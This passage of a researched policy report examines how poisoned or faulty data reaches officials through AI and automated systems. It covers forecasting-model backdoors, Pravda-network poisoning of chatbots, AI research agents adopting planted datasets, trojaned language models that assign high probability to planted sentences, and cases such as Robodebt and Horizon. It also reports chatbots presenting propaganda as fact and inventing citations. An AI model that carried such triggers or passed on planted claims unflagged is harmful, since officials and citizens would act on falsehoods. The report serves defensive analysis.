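More recent work plants hidden triggers in forecasting models. *BACKTIME* (2024) uses a pattern in the recent data to make a model predict figures the attacker has chosen. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls *BACKTIME* the first such attack on forecasting. *BadTime* (2025) extended the idea to long-term forecasts, which matter more to a planner whose suppliers take months to deliver. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers an organisation that trains a private model on public or purchased data that someone has already poisoned.

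The closest parallel to supply comes from electricity, where grid operators plan using forecasts of output from sources such as solar panels. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that make these forecasts. They found that getting a model to reproduce a preset false forecast accurately did not necessarily cause large losses on the grid. Their own attack used false forecasts selected for the harm they would do to operations, and it disrupted three simulated planning tasks more than earlier methods had. A supply office that judges its model only by average forecast error could likewise overlook a small error in the forecast for a part its aircraft need to fly.

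These results may not transfer well to military supply. Electricity data usually form a continuous series of readings, whereas 80 per cent of DLA's five million items average no demand in a year, so there is little pattern for a model or a trigger to use. An attacker would also need to get the trigger into the order history. That may become easier, because Bella wants the agency's models to also use vendors' commercial data, weather patterns and economic indicators. The extra data should improve the forecasts, but outsiders supply or influence some of it.

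There is very little direct evidence that anyone could cause a shortage by tampering with a military parts forecast. The available evidence comes from experiments on drug doses, electricity and similar data, mostly by researchers who controlled the training set. The evidence that bad logistics data causes harm is much better, but in those cases the data was bad because of neglect.

### The F-35's missing records

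The F-35 fighter depends on a logistics system that for years flagged airworthy aircraft as unfit to fly. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the problem at five US bases. The system, called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), used electronic records to track the remaining life of certain parts. F-35 policy required ALIS to hold a record for every such part before an aircraft could fly. Staff at all five bases said records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing.

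GAO blames poor data and does not describe any tampering. A simple rule about missing records was enough to produce the false warnings, without any AI. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018 had no electronic record. This neglect was long-standing, as suppliers had been sending parts without the required records since 2015.

At one base, unresolved problems with ALIS, mainly missing and inaccurate parts records, grounded aircraft for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours. Staff at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand that ALIS should have captured. That equals the work of two and a half to five people, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year.

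Commanders often overruled the system. At one base they commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty or missing records. This kept sound aircraft in the air, but users told GAO that squadrons which continually ignored false alerts might ignore a real one. Users also worried about overlooking something critical in their own spreadsheets. By December 2019 the Pentagon still had not determined how long the F-35 could safely fly without a connection to ALIS, so it didn't know how much it depended on the system.

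The Pentagon also took years to start measuring the harm. In 2014, GAO recommended a process for measuring ALIS's performance. In 2021, the Pentagon told Congress that it still could not collect data on how ALIS affected the fleet. It did not show GAO that it had established such a process until April 2026, and that process was for a successor to ALIS called the Operational Data Integrated Network.

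### Whether stock counts catch the mistake

A defender of AI in logistics could reply that supply offers far more feedback than targeting. Storekeepers can count stock, mechanics can inspect worn parts, and units will complain if their parts don't arrive. Buffers give planners time to change a bad order, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. Even ordinary forecasting error can act as a buffer. Bella reports that DLA's forecasts run 15 per cent too high overall. If a part had a true demand of 100 and a forecast of 115, an attacker who cut the forecast by 8 per cent would still leave it at nearly 106, above true demand.

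This reply is convincing for items that units use every week and suppliers deliver quickly. But 70 per cent of the items DLA stocks have lead times of more than six months. To cover a shortfall of 8 a week for 26 weeks, the depot in the example would need 208 spares instead of 60. Inspection also offers limited protection, since one reason to predict failures is to inspect parts less often.

Stock counts can also be unreliable. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cannot fully account for its F-35 spare parts, and that earlier reviews found no records of how many it had bought or where they all were. Through fiscal year 2025, the programme office's inventories covered only equipment worth more than $1 million. The counts it is making in 2026 use data that contractors give officials during site visits, so they are not an independent check of the contractors' records.

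A shortage can be obvious while its cause is unclear. The share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The programme office attributes the lack of spares partly to underestimating how many the fleet would need, but it also cites slow repairs, corrosion and limited factory capacity. Air Force officials add that some new jets arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late. If someone had also tampered with the parts forecast, the effect would have been hard to separate from these other problems.

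Even when people know about a shortage and its cause, they may be slow to correct it. GAO warned in 2019 that the F-35 programme was not planning to buy enough spares, but the programme office did not launch its new strategy until June 2025. The strategy needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031, and it depends on suppliers that may not be able to make some of the parts fast enough.

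Feedback is weakest for parts that nobody needs until a war starts. Giving such a part too low a priority causes no shortages or complaints in peacetime. The Defense Logistics Agency keeps a list of parts that are critical to major weapons, and Bella says the list must be updated for machine-learning models to prioritize the most important equipment.

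## False information in official briefings and reports

A false statement in a briefing may never cause visible trouble, whereas a bad parts forecast eventually causes a shortage. An official can base a policy on the statement, or repeat it to a foreign minister, without coming across the fact that contradicts it.

### How a claim loses its source

A fake video with the logo of the French magazine Le Point claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had deserted and stayed there illegally. Le Point had not reported this. A site in the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites that pose as news outlets, repeated the claim. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (2026), by Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that in late April 2026 Anthropic's chatbot Claude presented the claim as a genuine Le Point report and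 cited the Pravda site.

In July, Meta's chatbot also attributed the claim to Le Point, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

Nobody has reported that this claim reached a minister, but it easily could. An aide writing a note on Ukrainian refugees might use only the top of the chatbot's answer. The minister would then read that a respected French magazine had reported 20,000 deserters, with no mention of the video or the Pravda site.

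An AI system can pick up a published false claim by retrieving it to answer a question or by learning it in training. The system then summarises the claim in its own words, and a person copies the summary into a briefing. The source can be lost at any of these steps. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a November 2026 study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which collected 31,739 answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text. A reader could still find the source if the answer linked to it, but a link is easily lost when someone pastes the text into another document.

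Ordinary propaganda has to persuade the person who reads it. A French official who opens an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, can see who published it and discount it. With data poisoning, Hershkovitz points out, the user may never see the original manipulation. The article doesn't need to convince any human reader, because the official only has to trust the AI assistant or the aide who used it.

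### Audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims, according to Marchl and colleagues. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than sway people directly. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, reached the same conclusion about the German edition, which has published over 800,000 articles in three years, with invented facts and translation errors. But when NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, the chatbots cited the network only twice, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

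The best-known figure, from NewsGuard's March 2025 test of ten chatbots, is much higher. The chatbots repeated false claims that the network had spread 33.55 per cent of the time, refuted them 48.22 per cent of the time and otherwise gave no answer, according to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

Later audits range even more widely. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked broader questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda body, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data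 Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately asked about topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the audits counted. The table gives a broad and a narrow count for each audit, as a share of answers unless otherwise noted.

| Audit | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| GDI, Mistral Large | 71% repeated a contested or false claim | 34% presented it as true (calculated) |
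| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% repeated a contested or false claim | 20% presented it as true (calculated) |
| Demos, in InternetUA | 48% supported the claims or used them without naming their origin (calculated) | about 17% supported or amplified them |
| Maristany de las Casas | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources | two links to Pravda sites in 300 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 8% cited a Pravda site | 1% used a Pravda link to support a false claim |

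The choice of questions probably matters even more. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing its full set. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In their test, chatbots cited the network 34 times, always in response to narrow questions. Fourteen of those citations came in response to questions taken from NewsGuard. This supports their argument, but not very strongly, because ten of their 13 questions were narrow, leaving only three broad ones for comparison.

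The wording of a question also affects which sources the answer cites. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 18 per cent for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24 per cent for those that demanded evidence for one.

The most recent results don't show a clear trend. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots, which debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48 per cent in a March 2025 audit. But the earlier audit used ten chatbots, different claims and some prompts written in the voice of a propagandist, so the chatbots may not have improved as much as the figures suggest. In Marchl and colleagues' April test, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary users' prompts. Marchl and colleagues see this as a decline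 from its earlier record, though the number of answers is small.

A low average across broad questions should not reassure a government much, because officials often need to know obscure things. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a question an intelligence analyst might ask. Russian state-aligned sites claimed it had. GDI says it hadn't, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report. In one answer, Mistral said yes without any caveat. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude's answer is good, but someone shortening it to one line for a daily summary may well write that Russia has taken Volnoye.

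### Whether the network is to blame

The Pravda network may account for less of the damage than its size suggests. Of the 4,531 citations that NATO's researchers classified as coming from hostile sources, only 44, about 1 per cent, led to Pravda sites. The assistants much more often cited Russia's Foreign Ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language websites. These sources predate chatbots, and most of their publishers were presumably writing for people.

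Removing known sites from the search results doesn't necessarily remove the false claim from the answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers involving those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before. Thirty-four answers are too few to be conclusive. The Decoder reported that in an earlier case, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK instead.

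The audits also reveal little about what models learned in training, because a citation shows only that a chatbot retrieved a page when it answered. Even so, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that its developers filtered the network's domains out of their training data. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

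These audits all tested public chatbots, most with web access. None tested a government assistant that searches only an internal archive, where a Pravda article could appear only if someone had filed it.

### Research systems that find a corrupted dataset

An official who commissions a study may be even further from the source. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when an honest user asks an AI system to research a question and someone has planted an altered dataset where the system might look.

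In one threat model, the adversary copies a real dataset, changes it to favour a chosen conclusion and uploads the altered version to a public data platform with a misleading description. The adversary never touches the AI system and doesn't know what the user will ask. To keep the test fair, one researcher altered the data while another separately wrote the research questions, which never mentioned any dataset.

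The five topics included hiring discrimination, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, and immigration and fertility in Europe, all of which a ministry might plausibly study. For each topic, the researchers made two altered versions of the dataset that pointed to opposite conclusions, and made only one available at a time. Three AI systems carried out 450 runs and retrieved the altered dataset in 84 per cent of them. The false findings reached the system's results without a warning or caveat in 49.6 per cent of runs, and with one in another 9.8 per cent. The two opposite versions succeeded about equally often.

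| System | False findings with no caveat | Flagged a problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The systems flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs. They attributed it to poor methods or reporting in 23 of those and suspected deliberate manipulation in the other four. Sometimes they made the altered data look more trustworthy than its description did. One system claimed that the study behind the data had been pre-registered, meaning that its plan was recorded in advance. Others criticised the genuine dataset, repeating what the adversary had written about it.

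More demanding instructions reduced false conclusions, from 61 per cent of runs with a one-sentence request to 27 per cent when the request asked for a critical review of the evidence. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the systems retrieving the altered dataset less often. But retrieval fell only from 91 to 77 per cent, so the systems must also have used the data less once they had it. They still rarely recognised that anything was wrong with it.

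These rates may be higher than an adversary could achieve in practice. For ethical reasons, the researchers kept the altered data private and gave the systems a special search tool, with instructions to use it before searching more widely. Experts also disagree on the topics tested, so a surprising result would not look absurd. A language model scored the runs, though its scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45. Gyevnár and colleagues call the attack "so far unobserved" outside the laboratory. In a second set of runs, telling the systems to check where each dataset came from cut the number of false results reported without caveats to zero.

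### Reports that cite things that don't exist

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited one of his colleagues with a book Rudge had never heard of. He found about 20 errors, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

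In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

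Journalists found suspect citations in two other documents that year. In May, reporters at the American news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited seven sources that did not appear to exist. An epidemiologist named as the author of one confirmed that she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems. In September, CBC News reported at least 15 untraceable references in an education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Neither government confirmed at the time that AI was responsible. Gyevnár and colleagues cite a 2026 article by the news site Rest of World that covers five government or quasi-government cases over two years.

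An invented reference is an ordinary language model error, like the football match that Copilot invented and West Midlands Police cited. It is fairly easy to expose, because a reader who looks for the source won't find it. A planted falsehood is harder to expose because its source exists. The Pravda article about the deserters does make the claim that the chatbot attributes to it, and anyone who downloads an altered dataset can get the same results from it. The reader has to find out whether the source itself can be trusted, which takes longer and may require an expert.

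One reference in the Newfoundland plan is to a 2008 film that doesn't exist. The same reference appears in a university's guide to citing sources, as a made-up example. If a language model supplied it, the model was repeating something that a person had invented and published without intending to deceive anyone.

Rudge and the journalists could catch these mistakes because the reports were public. A confidential briefing has far fewer readers and often no reference list.

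### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true and every citation is accurate. Suppose four reports written in the capital say that a ceasefire is holding, and a fifth, from the only observers near the front, says that it isn't. A summary that cites only the first four will pass any check of its citations. To notice the omission, the reader would have to know that the fifth report existed.

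Similarly, the systems in Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment sometimes ignored the genuine dataset and used only the altered one. A reader who checked the resulting study against the data it cited would have found that they matched.

Checking citations catches unsupported claims but not omissions. NPR mentions a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. To measure omissions, someone would have to read everything the system could have used and decide what belonged in the summary, and none of these audits attempted that.

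The language and framing of a question can change which evidence an answer includes or leaves out. In the NATO study, 34.6 per cent of answers about Latvia cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state when the question was in Russian, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Latvian. Such sources appeared in 80 per cent of answers to questions about discrimination against Russian speakers and 56.7 per cent of answers to questions about minority-language rights. Two analysts at the same ministry could therefore receive quite different evidence on the same subject without either answer containing a false statement.

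The cause of an omission is hard to establish afterwards. The search may have missed a dissenting report, the model may have ranked it as unimportant, or someone may have changed the instructions. The report may also have been in a system the software couldn't search, as the 2019 remarks about the school in Minab were.

### Slanted briefings before AI

Officials received slanted briefings long before AI helped prepare them, and some acted on false claims from sources they had never met. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source was an informant codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned and American analysts had barely met. He later admitted that he had lied. The claim had passed through several summaries, which left out most of the doubts about it.

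An aide without a chatbot would probably use a search engine. NPR found that the first page of search results failed to challenge false claims more often than chatbots did, even though NPR passed any page with a single relevant and reliable link. Chatbots and search engines linked to state media at similar rates. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links beneath them, and an aide in a hurry may read only the summary.

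This comparison is the best evidence that an AI assistant can improve on what officials had before. But it covers claims NewsGuard had already debunked, and the questions were all in English, so it may not hold for obscure subjects. Search results also show who published each item, which an assistant's paragraph often doesn't.

An official can get to know a human adviser's bias. A minister who has worked with an ambassador for years may know that the ambassador always plays down his host government's faults, and can question him or allow for it. An AI assistant's bias may be too inconsistent for an official to learn. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

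## Automated decisions about citizens

A fault in the software that checks benefit claims or keeps accounts can repeat a bad decision thousands of times, whereas an official who trusts a false briefing usually makes only one. Each person affected gets a letter about a different sum and has no way of knowing how many others got one. The office sees individual disputes, many of which look like attempts to avoid a bill.

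Audits, courts and public inquiries have documented three such cases in detail: Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Robodebt and the British Post Office's Horizon. None involved modern AI. MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules that people had written, and Horizon was accounting software. The cases are still good evidence about reliance because in each one an institution acted on the output for years.

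None of the three is a known case of tampering either. MiDAS and Robodebt largely did what their designers intended, so their mistakes were ordinary errors. Horizon's case is closer to neglect, because its faults corrupted branch accounts and people responsible for the system had evidence of those faults.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether unemployed people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could find someone guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. When a claimant's statements didn't match an employer's wage records, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded fraud, even if the person had never seen the questionnaire.

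The state badly needed money. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent in the recession, and by 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review made public in December 2016 found an error rate of 93 per cent in the cases the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases from 2013 to 2015, in which staff had reportedly played some part. But by May 2017 it had also reversed 47.5 per cent of the fraud findings it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. According to Bridge Michigan,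 the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

Claimants complained to the agency, lawyers and local television. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) followed a year of the station's reports about innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency had said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016 the state's auditor general found that the agency still needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them. Claimants who don't know the reason for an accusation can't easily rebut it, and the agency had been treating a failure to respond as proof of the accusation.

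Lawsuits, press reports and the audit together forced the wider review. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, was demanding that the state re-examine all its fraud findings on its own initiative. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle a class action in 2022.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year, which the scheme divided evenly across the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this effectively assumed many recipients had stable earnings.

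Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. She then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Her benefit reports and tax record are both accurate, but the averaging creates a debt by making it look as if she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

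Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, about A$2,000 each. The debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips several years old to disprove them, and many probably decided it was easier to pay.

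Others did appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and many rulings against income averaging by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department generally accepted its losses rather than appealing to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public. The department could therefore keep using income averaging on other people despite repeated losses.

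The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice from inside the government about its legality. A Federal Court test case in November 2019 finally stopped the scheme when the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

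### Horizon

Horizon, software made by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Britain's post office branches. Faults in it produced apparent shortfalls, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, make them up. The Post Office also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, so the organisation that relied on the software was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

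According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before, a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. The increase should have made someone ask whether the software was at fault, but anyone who already trusted Horizon could just as easily attribute it to better detection of thieves whom paper accounts had missed.

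The harm went beyond convictions. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's report, which covers thousands of people the Post Office wrongly held responsible for shortfalls.

Many subpostmasters say that when they rang the helpline, staff told them nobody else had the problem. In May 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them, and by that autumn subpostmasters had formed an action group. The Post Office later hired an independent firm, Second Sight, to investigate, then sacked it in 2015. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies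 in branch accounts. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

The Post Office had better information than the people it accused. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that a number of senior people there knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. That access would have made tampering possible, and a subpostmaster on trial could not find out whether anyone had used it.

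### The presumption that a computer works

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof in criminal cases that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its records. Computer Weekly recounts that Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform.

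Some presumption of this kind is practical. Prosecutors use phone records, bank statements and till receipts every day, and few defendants dispute that the machines worked. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that a presumption starts to cause miscarriages of justice when it is unrealistic or when nobody could rebut it in practice. Horizon is an example of the second problem. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. In these cases, the prosecution's side controlled that access.

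The government has argued that changing the presumption would not have prevented the scandal. According to DIGIT, the government believes that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no presumption can protect a court from a party that misleads it. This is partly right, since a prosecutor willing to hide bug reports might also have produced a witness to swear that the computer worked. But if the prosecution had to demonstrate the computer's reliability, it would have to call such a witness, whom the defence could question about known faults. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue that opaque algorithms make the problem worse. With accounting software, an expert could at least locate the bug.

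The presumption appears to remain in force. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views on it from January to April 2025. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a requirement that courts be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence is reliable when a party could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. According to Lord Arbuthnot in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, which Arbuthnot said would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He also cited the minister's own comparison with France, Germany and India, which are all stricter about computer evidence and whose criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

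Changing the rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, had no agenda item on computer evidence at its June meeting (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). It did agree then that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system, but a court would still start by presuming that the system worked.

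Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The minister's allies and critics agreed that the question needed an answer, but they got only a promise of further work.

### AI models in recent decisions

In 2025 a language model helped choose which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs should cancel. ProPublica reported in June that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, had written a program that showed the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the department could do without it. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

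ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes and said he would never recommend simply following its output. Nobody has published an error rate for the recommendations, and a cancellation isn't necessarily a mistake. Errors in the contract values are easier to judge because each contract stated its price. As with the faults in the older systems, one design choice, cutting off the text, affected every long contract on the list. But unlike with those faults, nobody could have predicted from reading the program which false prices the model would produce.

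Even less is known about AI in visa decisions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. The article gave no error rate. Whether a post expresses support for a banned group is often a matter of judgement, so two careful officials might disagree on what counts as an error.

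Britain is extending AI to disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant evidence, which failed in the subpostmasters' cases. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* describes reforms that give prosecutors AI tools to help with this work. Such a tool might find a bug report that an overworked investigator had missed. But if the tool left the report out of the disclosed evidence, the defence would have no reason to ask for it.

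### What appeals can reveal

Citizens can contest an automated decision, whereas someone misclassified by a targeting system may be killed before they can object. Citizens also often have evidence that the system lacks, such as a payslip or a till roll, so an appeal can be an independent check on a single decision. The institution can use appeals to find faults in the system only if someone reviews many of them together.

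Suppose a faulty rule produces 40,000 wrong debts over two years, and one person in 20 appeals. The 2,000 appeals are spread across 100 adjudicators, so each sees a bad case only about once every five weeks. A manager who treats the system's output as proof sees 38,000 people who didn't contest their debts, and might report that 95 per cent of decisions went unchallenged. Someone who looked only at the appeals would find that the department had lost every one.

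Public lawsuits can spread a warning quickly. In spring 2025, US immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal records database, got roughly 6,400 matches and began terminating students' records. This was a database search rather than an AI model. Many of the students had only minor or dismissed charges. They sued, dozens of judges granted temporary relief, and within weeks the government began restoring the records. The students had support from universities and lawyers, and news coverage told them about each other's cases. Welfare claimants often lack this support and publicity. In the March debate on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Hamwee recalled a witness who described the data used in the justice system as "mostly about poor people".

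Appeals also reveal only some mistakes. People rarely appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received, and someone whom software never identified as eligible for a benefit may not know there is a decision to contest. Bridge Michigan reports that an audit found a later director of Michigan's unemployment agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Any fraudsters the system paid would have had no reason to appeal.

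Civil decisions are easier to reverse than military strikes. A fault in a shared system affects people in the same way, so an office that finally accepts the fault can search its records for everyone affected and cancel their debts together. Australia did this with Robodebt, and the UK Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions with a single act. But the Horizon inquiry's report links at least 13 suicides to the system, and the Robodebt commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

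## Why the decision-maker may get no warning

A warning signal is anything that gives a decision-maker reason to suspect an output is wrong before acting on it, such as an error message, a colleague's doubt or an old date on a record. People who say an official had no warning may mean any of four situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What happened to the warning | Earlier cases | What would help |
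|---|---|---|
| None existed | A launcher that a classifier dismissed and that never fired | A new source of information, such as a search through a sample of what the software dismissed |
| It existed but did not reach the person deciding | The 2019 note about the school in Minab; the wider air picture that the Patriot battery had no equipment to receive | A link between those who hold the warning and those who act |
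| It arrived, but people overrode or disbelieved it | The bypassed alerts before the Minab strike; the evidence of faults in Horizon; the correct identification that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected | A requirement to justify overriding it, and fewer false alarms |
| It looked like normal variation | The parts forecast that ran 8 per cent low | Longer records and a second method to compare with |

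The football match that Copilot invented is a borderline case. Nobody had noticed the error, so there was no warning, but anyone who checked a fixture list would have discovered the mistake.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A link between databases would have put the 2019 note in front of the planners at Minab, but commanders who bypassed the alerts might have bypassed the note too. A new detector would have given those commanders another alert, which they could also have bypassed. Stricter rules about alerts don't help when a fault never triggers one.

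### Why a compromised output looks sound

A classifier's score reflects how closely a picture matches the patterns the model learned in training. If someone has poisoned the training pictures so that the model associates a painted mark with trucks, a launcher carrying that mark closely matches the learned pattern for a truck, and the wrong label gets a high score. Software that looks up a building by its coordinates can likewise report a perfect match when the entry is out of date.

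A language model may give a planted sentence a higher probability than an ordinary one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, explains why. Once a poisoned model has produced the first word of a sentence that an attacker trained it to repeat, it tends to give each following word a high probability. An officer who used these probabilities to decide which sentences to check would tend to skip the planted one.

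People are also less likely to question an output that suits them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this confirmation bias among the risks of military decision support in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. They add that a language model may produce what its operator wants to hear, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when a higher one would complicate the mission. The operator would then not see the figure most likely to make them stop and check.

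A routine test is unlikely to include a rare trigger. If one input in a million contains it, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. If it did, the testers would see a single mistake, which they would probably record as an ordinary error.

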